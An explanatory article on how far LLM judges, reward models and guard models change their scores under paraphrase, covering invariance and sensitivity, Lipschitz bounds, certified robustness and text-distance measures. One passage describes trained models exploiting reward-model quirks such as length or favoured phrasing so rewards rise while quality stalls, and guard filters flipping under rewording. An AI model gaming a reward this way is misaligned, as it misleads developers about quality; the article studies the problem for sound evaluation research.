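# How robust LLM-based text evaluators are to paraphrase and changes in surface wording

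## What an LLM evaluator is and when wording should not matter

An LLM-based text evaluator uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to score texts, label them or choose between them. AI developers use evaluators to compare models, screen out unsafe replies and provide feedback for training other models. Researchers have also built them to mark essays. Human ratings remain the usual standard of comparison, but rating by people is slow and expensive, and evaluators now do much of it.

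The same content can be worded in many ways. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) argue in *JudgeSense*, a study of twenty-five LLM judges, that an evaluator is partly measuring phrasing if its verdict changes with the wording when only the content should count. An evaluator can have this fault and still agree well with people on average, because an average doesn't show what happens to individual items.

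### Three kinds of evaluator

A prompted judge is a general language model that receives a text together with written instructions for grading it. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) lists the usual forms of the task: comparing two texts, giving a number, or writing a critique guided by a rubric (a written set of grading criteria). In the tasks used by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a judge gives a label when it answers YES or NO to whether a statement is factually correct, a score when it rates a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and a preference when it names which of two passages better answers a query.

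A reward model takes a user's request x and a response y, without a grading instruction, and returns one number, r(x, y), with higher numbers for better responses. Developers often train it on pairs of responses to the same request, where a person or another model has marked the better one. Training increases σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winning response, y_l is the losing one, and σ converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters this formula, so a reward of 3.2 means little unless it is compared with the reward of another response to the same request. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of altered inputs for reward models, uses the request "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The answer "Dolphin and shark" should get a higher reward than a sentence that lists sharks, whales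 and dolphins, since the user asked for two. Some of the reward models in that benchmark resemble prompted judges, because they are LLMs that read both responses inside a prompt template and name the better one.

A guard model is trained to rate how safe a response is, and developers place it between a chatbot and its users as a filter. It typically produces a score between 0 and 1, which a cut-off, often 0.5, converts into the label "safe" or "unsafe". In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give an example of the filter going wrong. The refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." scored 0.98 (safe), but the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." scored 0.41 (unsafe). The second sentence adds a remark about the conversation, but both are refusals and neither could harm anyone.

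### Rewording the text and rewording the instruction

A prompted judge receives an instruction and a text to grade, and an experimenter can reword either. Both kinds of experiment go by names like "paraphrase robustness" or "prompt sensitivity", and it is easy to cite a result from one as if it applied to the other.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tests changes in the wording of the graded text. It has a language model paraphrase a response, changing the words and sentence structure but keeping the facts, and then checks whether the judge gives the paraphrase the score that the original should have. The instruction stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead reword the instruction and keep the graded statement identical to the byte. They replace "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." with "Is the following statement accurate? Answer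 with one word: YES or NO."

A judge could be robust to changes in the wording of the graded text but not of the instruction, or the reverse, and the two failures have different effects. If scores change when the graded text is reworded, two writers who make the same point get different marks. If scores change when the instruction is reworded, two research teams that grade the same essays with differently worded instructions get different results, although each team may have treated every writer alike.

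The experiments also differ in how hard it is to show that the meaning was preserved. When experimenters paraphrase the graded texts, any paraphrase may change the meaning, so someone has to check each one. Paraphrased instructions are easier to check because a small set serves a whole benchmark. Bellibatlu and colleagues cover 880 items with twenty instruction templates, few enough to print in full. But they concede that their automatic checks (same answer options, no reversed question) cannot prove that two instructions call for the same judgement. Some studies change more than wording. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compares whole instruction packages, and a judge given different criteria or a different answer format may justifiably answer differently.

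The word "prompt" is also ambiguous. In work on reward models, it normally means the user's request. When Wu and colleagues paraphrase a prompt, turning the ocean question into a request to identify two species that inhabit the sea, they are changing the material being evaluated, and no grading instruction is involved.

A verdict can change for reasons other than wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates the effect of wording from noise across repeated runs on identical input, a preference for whichever response comes first, and disagreement between judge models.

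### Invariance and sensitivity

A good evaluator needs more than stability under rewording. An evaluator that gives every text a 7 would pass every test of stability, but it would be useless because its scores would not distinguish good texts from bad ones.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) define two requirements for a judge, invariance and sensitivity, in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. J(x, c) is the verdict that a judge J gives to a text x under a criterion c, and Tx is the text after an edit T. Invariance requires that J(Tx, c) = J(x, c) whenever the edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged. Sensitivity requires that J(Tx, c) ≠ J(x, c) whenever the edit changes the correct verdict. S is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same, and R is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. An evaluator that always gives a 7 has S = 1 and R = 0, while a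 judge that flips its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. An equally weighted average would give both judges 0.5, so S and R should be reported separately. Chen and colleagues also prove that any combination of S and R is possible, so a judge's sensitivity cannot be inferred from its invariance.

Both conditions take their form from tests that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in 2020 for models on ordinary language tasks. Exact equality is a strict requirement for a score on a fine scale, where a change from 71 to 72 hardly matters. A Lipschitz bound relaxes it by limiting the change in score to a fixed multiple of the distance between the two texts.

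An evaluator that always gives a 7 is consistent but useless, and milder versions of this fault do occur. An earlier release of JudgeSense, which has since been withdrawn, put the correct candidate first in every comparison, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that almost always repeated their own verdicts but strongly favoured one position in the pair. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score 300 responses three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses and the other for 92.3%, but their correlations with human ratings were only 0.275 and 0.340. The responses came from a very small and outdated model, so the correlations may not carry over to better writing, but they still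 show that a judge can repeat its scores without getting them right. Training can also produce this fault. When Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give all paraphrases of a response their average score, the labels flipped less, partly because the models drifted towards calling everything safe.

A judge can give stable verdicts under harmless rewording and still often miss changes in meaning. Chen and colleagues had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed. Edits to layout, register and clause order left the verdict unchanged 94.5% of the time, but edits that made a claim broader or more certain changed it only 31.9% of the time. Strengthening a quantifier, for instance from "some cases" to "all cases", changed the verdict in 44.5% of trials, while deleting a hedge such as "may" changed it in 21.0%. Human annotators had confirmed the direction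 of these edits, so the result does not rest on one model's assessment of another. It does depend on the cut-offs between verdicts, which the researchers applied to graded scores and set at a point where invariance was high. A looser cut-off would have detected more changes in meaning but produced more false alarms. The figures also cover only overclaiming, and a judge may do better on plain factual errors.

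A sensible test therefore includes both kinds of edit. Dev and colleagues test paraphrases and changes of layout and length, which should leave the score unchanged, alongside rewrites that deliberately break the rubric, which should change it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) focus on sensitivity in *DHP Benchmark*. They damage good texts with typos, invented names or shuffled sentences and check whether the scores fall.

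Testing evaluators with perturbed texts predates prompted judges. Sai and colleagues used the method in 2021 to test automatic metrics, the formulas that scored generated text before LLMs took over. An error analysis in *Neural Text Generation from Rich Semantic Representations* (2019) had pointed to the sensitivity to surface wording of BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference text. Of the differences it examined, 47.1% were harmless variants of spelling, punctuation or grammar.

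### When wording should count

Whether a change in wording should affect a score depends on what the evaluator is supposed to grade. For example, "Josh will call Brian after work" and "A call will be made to Brian by Josh after work" report the same fact, so they deserve the same score for accuracy. The second sentence is clumsy, so it deserves a lower score for style.

The pair is shortened from an example in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which presents eighteen kinds of edit, each designed to damage one aspect of a text without affecting unrelated ones. Another of the paper's edits has Josh *not* calling Brian. That sentence is false but reads as smoothly as the original, so the accuracy score should drop and the fluency score should stay the same. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, because one added word can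 reverse a claim that a complete rewrite of the paragraph might preserve.

Developers write such distinctions into their grading prompts. The semantic grading prompt in *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026) awards 1 or 0 for meaning and accepts any equivalent phrasing. The fluency prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) rules out any penalty for false claims. In *MAGIC* (2025), one LLM scores only the grammar and mechanics of essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, from 0 to 6. Because that LLM evaluates the wording itself, its score should change when a rewrite makes the grammar or mechanics better or worse.

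Some cases are less clear. The answer-checking prompt in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) allows synonyms and small grammatical slips but rejects an answer whose grammar is so broken that the meaning becomes unclear. Graders may disagree about when bad wording becomes missing content. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with edits meant only to lengthen a sentence. Their generator had added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. Even after they removed those phrases, annotators disagreed about whether a more precise description changes the claim. Pairwise agreement was 0.976 on changes of register and 0.404 on added elaboration, so the team dropped the elaboration edits from the test of invariance. This makes experiments that treat longer paraphrases as obviously equivalent somewhat suspect.

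Researchers have found ways to handle edits whose proper effect on a score is unclear. Wang and colleagues asked ten experts which criterion each kind of damage should affect and used the votes as weights, so an edit can count partly against coherence and partly against fluency. Wu and colleagues note that putting a response inside quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably spoils its style, which could justify a lower reward. They therefore make the same kind of change to both responses in a pair and check whether the better one still gets the higher reward.

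A clear criterion helps only if the judge applies it, and judges tend to mix criteria up. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score summaries on four criteria, its scores for the different criteria were much more closely correlated than human scores were, and they saw similar problems in GPT-4. Those models are old now, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) still gave the judge one criterion at a time in its main runs, partly to keep its impression on one from affecting its scores on the others. Human graders have the same weakness, known as the halo effect. In a rewording experiment, a drop in an "accuracy" score may therefore be a penalty for style. If the prompt asks only for overall quality, it is hard to say whether the drop was a mistake.

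### Why unstable scores matter

Evaluators rank AI systems on public leaderboards, where many systems have similar scores. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that, for each of four judges, between a fifth and three-quarters of the leaderboard lay within the judge's own noise floor. With the noisier judges, near-tied systems in the middle of the table changed places when the experimenters reran the evaluation. A change of wording is another source of variation, and it could change the order of systems whose scores are close.

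Large reorderings are not typical, though. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, which studies the judge of the Arena-Hard benchmark, an unchanged rerun moved the overall score by only about one point, even though 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total. The stable total is reassuring for someone who only wants the ranking, but much less so for someone who uses the individual verdicts as training labels or as evidence in a safety review. A guard model passes or fails each response separately, so errors do not cancel out, and a rewording that moves a response across the cut-off lets a harmful reply through or blocks a harmless one.

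The worry is greater when a reward model is used to train another model, because training makes high-scoring kinds of response more common. If the reward model scores some turn of phrase too highly, the trained model will tend to use it more, and rewards will rise while quality stays flat or falls. Length is a familiar candidate for this problem. In the human votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues drew on, annotators chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons, and a reward model trained on such votes can learn to favor length as well as quality. Poor sensitivity to wording that matters can also distort training. If a reward model gives a hedged claim and an overconfident one the same score, its scores do not encourage the trained model to keep the hedge.

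## How a Lipschitz bound limits the change in a score

To state a Lipschitz bound exactly, let s(x) be the score that an evaluator gives to text x, and let d(x, y) be the distance between texts x and y on some chosen measure. The condition is

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

for every pair of texts. In words, two scores never differ by more than L times the distance between the texts. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that makes this true. With L = 2, texts that are 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.2 in score, and texts that are 0.01 apart by at most 0.02.

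Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes Lipschitz continuity as a measure of the worst-case sensitivity of a network's outputs to small changes in its input. A single pair of similar texts with very different scores is enough to raise the Lipschitz constant L, even if the evaluator is steady on all other pairs.

A low Lipschitz constant does not by itself make an evaluator good, because an evaluator that gives every text a 7 has L = 0, the lowest possible value.

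L is measured in points of score per unit of distance, so a constant of 2 for a guard model that scores from 0 to 1 is not directly comparable to a constant of 2 for a judge that grades from 1 to 10. A prompted judge needs separate constants for rewording the graded text and rewording the instruction. L here refers to the graded text unless the instruction is mentioned.

The constant defined above is global because it covers every pair of texts. A local constant covers only changes to one text, or to texts in a small region around it. Suppose rewording changes an evaluator's scores only slightly for ordinary essays but a lot for one-line answers. The one-line answers will make the global constant high, so the resulting bound will be much larger than the amount an essay's score could actually move. A local constant for an essay gives a tighter limit, but each essay needs its own calculation.

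### When the order of two responses is safe

Evaluators often have to say which of two responses is better, and a Lipschitz bound can show when rewording cannot reverse the answer. Suppose response A scores m points more than response B. Someone rewords both, producing A′ and B′, and neither moves further than a distance r from its original. At worst, A's score falls by Lr while B's rises by Lr, so

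s(A′) − s(B′) ≥ (s(A) − Lr) − (s(B) + Lr) = m − 2Lr.

A′ still scores higher if 2Lr is less than m.

Suppose the Lipschitz constant is L = 2 and A originally leads B by m = 0.5. If rewording moves each response by at most r = 0.1, the lead can shrink by at most 2Lr = 0.4, so A′ still leads by at least 0.1. If r = 0.15, the lead can shrink by up to 0.6. The order may well stay the same, but the bound no longer rules out B′ finishing up to 0.1 ahead. The bound guarantees the order only when r < m/(2L), which is 0.125 in this example. If only one response is reworded, the condition is Lr < m, and the limit on r doubles to 0.25.

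A guard model compares one score with a fixed cut-off, so the same reasoning applies, but only one score can change. The refusal that scored 0.98 in Pinneri and Louizos's example was 0.48 above a cut-off of 0.5. If that guard model had L = 2, no rewording within a distance of 0.24 could change the refusal's label to unsafe.

The safe distance shrinks in proportion to the margin between the two scores, so close comparisons are the hardest to protect. With L = 2 and a margin of 0.05, the safe distance is 0.0125, which may be too small to cover even a one-word change.

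For reward models, the useful measure of robustness is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, m/L, rather than L alone. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both L and the margins by ten but leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. A reward model with L = 20 may therefore be at least as robust as one with L = 2 if its margins are ten times as wide.

### Proven bounds and sampled ratios

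The guarantee needs a value of L that holds for every relevant pair of texts. A pair's empirical Lipschitz ratio is the change in score divided by the distance between the two texts. Since no pair's ratio can exceed L, the largest ratio in a sample is a lower bound on L. An experiment therefore cannot supply the value that the guarantee needs.

Pinneri and Louizos's two refusals, for example, scored 0.98 and 0.41, a difference of 0.57. If some distance measure put them 0.3 apart, the ratio of score difference to distance would be 1.9, so L would have to be at least 1.9 for that guard model. Another pair with a ratio of 5 would raise this lower bound to 5, but no additional pair could reduce it. A study with 10,000 pairs will therefore tend to report a higher maximum ratio than a study with 100 pairs, even if both tested the same evaluator.

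Using a sampled maximum as L can overstate the safe distance. With m = 0.5, a sampled maximum of 1.9 implies a safe distance of about 0.13, but if the true constant is 5, the safe distance is 0.05.

A proof uses the evaluator's internal weights to derive an upper bound on L. The true value of L therefore lies between the largest observed ratio and the smallest proved bound, which can be very far apart. In *Fitting Is Not Enough*, a study of compressed language models, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) note that computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. They therefore rely on estimates.

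Xu and colleagues' experiment shows how a few extreme cases can determine a sampled maximum. They measured how steeply the prediction error of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, changed in response to very small changes in the vector representing an input token (a word or part of a word). The slope was below 0.02 for nearly all the tokens in the sequence. A handful had much larger slopes and produced spikes in the estimated lower bound, which otherwise levelled off as the number of tokens grew. The average slope followed a similar trend at a lower level, and they use it as a practical indicator of smoothness. They say explicitly that an average isn't a Lipschitz constant. It could not support the ranking guarantee, because the pair that reverses a ranking may be one of the extreme cases.

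They also found that storing the model's weights at 3-bit precision noticeably increased these slopes, even though its prediction error barely changed. They did not test evaluators, but the result suggests that a compressed judge may be less steady than the original even when it is about as accurate.

### Where the bound fails

If the chosen distance measures only meaning, a perfect paraphrase is at distance zero from the original. The right-hand side of the condition is then L · 0 = 0, so the two scores must be equal, which is the exact invariance the bound was meant to relax. If the scores differ by even 0.001, no finite L satisfies the condition.

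Small nonzero distances cause a milder version of the same problem. If a judge's score varies by 0.02 between two runs on the same text, two texts at a distance of 0.001 can easily show a ratio of 20, which reflects run-to-run noise more than any effect of wording.

The usual repair is to add a tolerance τ:

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) + τ.

Scores of perfect paraphrases may now differ by up to τ. The ranking guarantee becomes 2(Lr + τ) < m, so a larger tolerance requires a larger margin m. With L = 2, r = 0.1 and m = 0.5, a tolerance of 0.04 preserves the guarantee, since 2(0.2 + 0.04) = 0.48. A tolerance of 0.06 gives 0.52, which exceeds m, so the guarantee no longer holds. Researchers need to fix τ before they look at the results, for instance from repeated runs on unchanged texts. Otherwise they can make any evaluator look smooth, because on a scale from 0 to 1 every evaluator satisfies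 the condition with L = 0 and τ = 1.

Whole-number grades can also make a score jump when the probabilities behind it barely change. Suppose a judge outputs its most probable grade, and a tiny change in wording lowers the probability of a 6 from 51% to 49% and raises the probability of a 7 from 49% to 51%. The score rises by a full point. If the two texts were 0.001 apart, the ratio of the score change to the distance between them would be 1,000. A guard model's labels jump in the same way at the cut-off. Averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities, would replace the jump with a small shift.

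Edit distance avoids infinite ratios, because two different texts are always at least one edit apart. On a 1–10 scale, scores can differ by at most 9, so L = 9 holds for every judge, including one that grades at random. This bound is almost uninformative, because it allows a single edit to move a text from one end of the scale to the other.

Unless a judge gives every text the same whole-number score, its Lipschitz constant L must be between 1 and 9, inclusive. The lower limit is 1 because any text can be turned into any other by single edits, so if two texts score differently, at least one of those edits must change the score by 1 or more. Even L = 1 allows nine edits to move a score across the whole scale, and paraphrasing a paragraph takes far more than nine.

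A judge that grades accuracy well must have a large Lipschitz constant L under edit distance. Inserting "not" into "Josh will call Brian after work" is one edit if the unit is a word, and it might rightly lower an accuracy score from 9 to 2, which requires L to be at least 7. The passive version, "A call will be made to Brian by Josh after work", is seven word edits from the original and should keep its 9 for accuracy. With L = 7, the bound allows its score to move by 7 × 7 = 49 points on a scale only 9 points wide, so an L large enough for the negation doesn't limit the score change for the paraphrase at all. No choice of L solves this problem, though a better distance can help.

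### What has been proved for text classifiers

Despite these limits, there is a proven Lipschitz bound for convolutional text classifiers, which have an older and simpler design than current language models. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents the bound as part of a method called LipsLev. Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance, which the paper counts in characters.

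The classifier converts each character into a vector, passes a sliding window over the sequence of vectors one or more times, adds up the results and produces a score for each possible label. LipsLev finds a Lipschitz constant for each of these layers and multiplies the constants together.

1. Inserting or deleting a character adds or removes one vector, so its effect is at most the length of the longest character vector. Replacing a character swaps one vector for another, so its effect is at most the largest distance between two character vectors. The larger of these two numbers is the constant for the first layer.
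2. A window that is q characters wide brings each vector into q different sums, each time through a different table of weights. The constant for that layer is the sum of the sizes of the q tables.
3. The final layer turns the total into label scores. For any two labels, its constant is the size of the difference between their weights.

An edit can change the length of the sequence, so distances between vectors of fixed length do not apply in the middle of the network. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead use ERP distance, a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors. For sequences of raw characters, it can reproduce ordinary edit distance, which lets them use the edit distance between two texts to bound the difference in their label scores.

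The product, G, limits how much one character edit can change the margin between two labels. Dividing the margin by G and rounding down gives the certified radius, the number of edits that provably cannot change the label. If the margin is 2.6 and G is 1, no two edits can change the label. The factor of 2 from the ranking guarantee does not appear here because G already bounds the change in the difference between the two scores.

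Ordinary training produces values of G that are too large to be useful. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, one version of the classifier reached 89.0% accuracy, but its G was about 2,850 and the method could certify none of its predictions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. Accuracy fell to 62.8%, and verified accuracy rose to 7.3%. Verified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly with a proof that small edits cannot change the label.

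They also tried adding a penalty for large Lipschitz constants to the training objective. With a strong penalty, the classifier had a constant close to zero, a verified accuracy of 55.7% and an ordinary accuracy of 56.2%. The apparent improvement in verified accuracy is misleading, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would also score 55.7% on this data. The penalty had produced a classifier that was nearly the same as the evaluator that always gives a 7.

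Results were better on AG-News, where the task is to identify the topic of a news item. The most accurate version labelled 74.80% of items correctly. LipsLev verified that 38.80% of items would keep their correct label after any single character edit, and 13.93% after any two. To see how conservative the bound was, the researchers also tried every possible single edit, up to 85,686 variants for one text, and found that 62.07% of items kept their correct label whichever edit was made, so LipsLev had missed more than a third of these. But the exhaustive check took about 29 seconds per item, compared with about a hundredth of a second for LipsLev, and was impractical for two edits. The strongest two-edit attack they tried left 46.47% of items correctly labelled, so the true figure for two edits is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

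These guarantees cover much smaller changes than most paraphrases make. One or two character edits are enough for a typo or the occasional changed word, but the passive sentence about Josh and Brian requires many more. Sorting news by topic is also easier than grading an essay. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention other work that comes closer to covering paraphrase, including a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues that handles synonyms, inserted and deleted words, and changes of word order. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text, and its guarantees hold with high probability rather than certainty.

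### Why large models are out of reach

LipsLev does not cover Transformers, the design used in nearly all current language models, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues give several reasons. Transformers usually read tokens of several characters each, so a proof would have to account for how a one-character edit changes the way the text is split into tokens. Feeding the model single characters would avoid this, but character-level Transformers do poorly on some tasks. The standard Transformer also has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be any vectors. Researchers have built modified versions that have one, or have calculated local constants, mainly for image models, but extending either approach to edit distance is hard.

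Even when every layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, multiplying the constants becomes a poor way to bound the whole network as the number of layers grows. Xu and colleagues call the product the simplest upper bound but a very loose one. It is loose because each constant describes its own layer's worst case, and multiplying them treats all the worst cases as happening together.

A two-layer network shows how the product of the layers' constants can exceed the network's true constant. The first layer takes a pair of numbers, doubles the first and halves the second. The second layer halves the first number and doubles the second. Each layer can double a difference between two inputs, so each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. But the second layer undoes the first, so the output equals the input and the true constant is 1. With thirty-two such layers, alternating in the same way, the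 true constant is still 1, but the product is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. For a score between 0 and 1, a bound that large would protect a ranking only against changes smaller than any actual rewording produces.

Real networks don't cancel so neatly, and a better method could account for some of the interactions between layers. But with margins like 0.5, a bound for a judge would be useful only if it were within a small multiple of the true constant, and there is no sign of such a bound for models of this size.

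### A guarantee that needs no distance

Information theory offers a different kind of guarantee, in which no distance between texts appears. It applies to metrics that score a response by how much it reveals about a reference text, such as an expert's answer to the same question. Let X be the response and Y the reference. Their mutual information, I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Now let X′ be a reworded version of X, written without access to Y. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that

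I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Rewording cannot add information about the reference. If everything in X that bears on Y can be recovered from X′, the same theorem applies in the opposite direction, so X and X′ carry the same amount of information about Y. A faithful paraphrase therefore doesn't change the score, however many words it changes. Removing relevant content lowers the score, so the guarantee covers some sensitivity as well as invariance, whereas a Lipschitz bound only limits how much the score can change.

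The theorem, however, applies to true probabilities. Nobody knows the true probability of an expert's answer given a particular response, so a practical metric has to use a language model's estimate. Rewording the response may change that estimate, and with it the score. Assuming the estimates are accurate comes close to assuming the problem has been solved. The guarantee also applies to averages over a population of texts, so single scores can still move in either direction.

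Replacing every letter in a text with the next one in the alphabet is reversible, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged. A perfect metric based on mutual information would therefore give the resulting gibberish the same score as the original text. The guarantee is useful for grading accuracy and coverage of content, but not when the evaluator should also grade wording.

### The nearest measurements

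No one appears to have published a Lipschitz constant, proven or estimated from a sample, for a prompted judge under paraphrase. Some studies have measured or assumed something similar in other settings, and their figures are easy to mistake for evidence about judges.

Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, needed a Lipschitz assumption for a method of generating text. They assumed that if a small change to the input barely alters a model's probabilities for the next token, it also barely alters the value of the text that follows. To check this, they added small random noise to the vectors representing each of 100 prompts from collections of mathematics, programming and science problems. For each altered prompt, they recorded the total variation distance between the old and new next-token probabilities, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They also recorded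 the change in the continuation's log-likelihood, which indicates how probable the continuation is under the model.

A straight line fitted through the origin had a slope of about 0.04, while the 95th percentile of the individual ratios Δᵢ/dᵢ was about 1.5, where dᵢ is the distance for pair i and Δᵢ is the change in value. Both figures come from the same data, but they weight the pairs differently. The least-squares slope, Σ dᵢΔᵢ / Σ dᵢ², is an average of the ratios in which each pair has a weight of dᵢ², so pairs that are far apart dominate it. For example, suppose one pair has a distance of 0.5 and a change of 0.02, and another has a distance of 0.01 and a change of 0.015. Their ratios are 0.04 and 1.5, but the fitted slope is 0.041 because the first pair has 2,500 times the weight of the second.

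The choice of constant greatly affects the ranking guarantee. With a margin of 0.5, a constant of 0.04 gives a safe distance of 6.25. Distances cannot exceed 1, so this would mean that no rewording could change the order. A constant of 1.5 gives a safe distance of about 0.17. One ratio in twenty was higher than 1.5, so neither constant is an upper bound on L and neither can guarantee the order.

Evans and colleagues take their results as evidence that paraphrases have only modest effects, but their experiment added random noise to a model's input vectors instead of paraphrasing text, and it didn't test a judge. They also warn that the assumption may not hold for scoring rules that jump, and a judge that gives whole-number grades uses such a rule.

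Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, come closer to LLM-based evaluation in one respect, because their scores come from a prompted judge. They want to measure how much each source document contributes to an AI-written summary, so that platforms could pay the sources' writers. In their experiment, GPT-4o summarized up to eight Amazon reviews in answer to a question about a product. GPT-4o then rated the summary from 0 to 10 for how well it covered the relevant information, and the researchers averaged four ratings to reduce noise.

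One part of their analysis assumes a Lipschitz condition on the reviews. Let v(S) be the rating of a summary based on a set of reviews S. Adding review i changes the rating by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and adding review j instead changes it by v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). Under the condition, if the two reviews are close, these changes differ by at most L times the embedding distance between the reviews. Since v(S) cancels, the condition limits how much the rating can change when one review replaces another close to it.

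Two reviews with nearby embeddings may express the same opinion in different words or make different points about the same controller. The condition covers both cases, so a constant estimated from such pairs would mix the effects of wording and content. The judge also rates summaries that GPT-4o writes from the reviews, not the reviews themselves. Ye and Yoganarasimhan attribute about 53% of the random variation in their results to writing the summaries and 47% to rating them. A large constant could come from an unstable summarizer even if the judge always gave the same summary the same score. Their main theorem doesn't depend on the condition, and the part of their analysis that does is in an appendix.

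*Task Facet Learning* (Juneja, Jajoo and colleagues, 2024), a paper about improving prompts automatically, briefly reports that the change in a model's error for a given change in its prompt was more stable for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. This is a Lipschitz-type ratio, with distance measured between instructions instead of graded texts. But the models were carrying out tasks such as answering questions, and both are now several generations old, so the comparison gives little idea of how a current judge would respond to a reworded grading instruction.

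## Deciding how far apart two texts are

A Lipschitz bound is only as informative as the distance measure it uses. Researchers usually measure how close two texts are by counting edits, comparing embeddings, or asking either a language model or people whether the texts mean the same thing. They also use these methods to choose which rewordings count as paraphrases in an experiment, so an error in measuring distance can look like an error by the evaluator.

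### Counting edits

Edit distance comes from a table. Let D(i, j) be the fewest edits that turn the first i words of one text into the first j words of the other. Then

D(i, j) = min{D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c}.

The three options are to delete a word, insert a word, or pair two words, where c is 0 if the paired words are identical and 1 if they differ. The last entry in the table is the distance. The same procedure works for characters. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text normalizes it to between 0 and 1.

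Edit distance is exact and takes little compute, but it gives every edit the same weight, so the "not" that reversed the claim about Josh and Brian counted for less than the harmless change to the passive voice. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same pattern using word overlap in a set of short software and clinical instructions. Word overlap is the number of words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Reversed instructions had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful full rewrites about 0.06. On texts like these, edit distance ranks closeness in meaning almost exactly backwards, because people usually reverse a sentence by adding or swapping a word and restate it by replacing most of the words.

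### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training pulls the vectors of related texts together. The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Some researchers take 1 − cos(u, v) as the distance. Others scale the vectors to length 1 and use the straight-line distance, √(2(1 − cos(u, v))). Both versions put pairs in the same order, but a pair with a similarity of 0.96 is 0.04 apart on one and 0.28 apart on the other. The same change in score therefore gives an empirical Lipschitz ratio seven times as large with the cosine version.

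Embeddings can recognize a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, but their typical error is to rate a sentence as too similar to its opposite. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) says the Czech sentences for "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work" are likely to get a high similarity score. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available". Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

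Frias found the same error in working software. A check was supposed to flag rewritten instructions that no longer meant the same as the original, but it flagged only those whose cosine similarity to the original was below 0.60. "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and a version beginning "Administer the study drug" scored 0.96. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test, and the lowest similarity among them was 0.83. Even a cut-off tuned on the test data reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

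Embeddings contain some information about negation. Frias first compared reversals of meaning that kept most of the original words with paraphrases that replaced them, using nine embedding setups on two tasks. In 13 of the 18 combinations, every reversal was closer to the original than every paraphrase. Frias then compared reversals and paraphrases with similar word overlap. The chance that a paraphrase was closer than a reversal ranged from 44% to 81.5%, and on pairs with high overlap the two best setups reached 79% to 90%. The test sets had only ten pairs of each kind, labelled by one person, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But they suggest that the better models' embeddings reflect a reversal, and that differences in word overlap usually outweigh its effect. Someone paraphrasing essays can't avoid those differences, because a thorough paraphrase changes most of the words.

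Selecting paraphrases by a cosine-similarity cut-off can therefore let in sentences that reverse the original meaning and exclude faithful rewrites. It can also make the models under test look more robust. *PSF-Med* (2026), a benchmark of reworded questions for medical models that interpret images, keeps paraphrases with a similarity of at least 0.90 and notes that a stricter cut-off would remove more of the cases where the models fail.

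### The two refusals

Two refusals from Pinneri and Louizos's guard-model study show how much a sensitivity estimate depends on the distance measure. The safety scores of "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." differed by 0.57. The sentences are six word edits apart, so the score changed by 0.57/6 = 0.095 per edit. If we assume an embedding distance of 0.2 instead, the change per unit of distance is 0.57/0.2 = 2.85. With an assumed distance of 0.05, it is 11.4.

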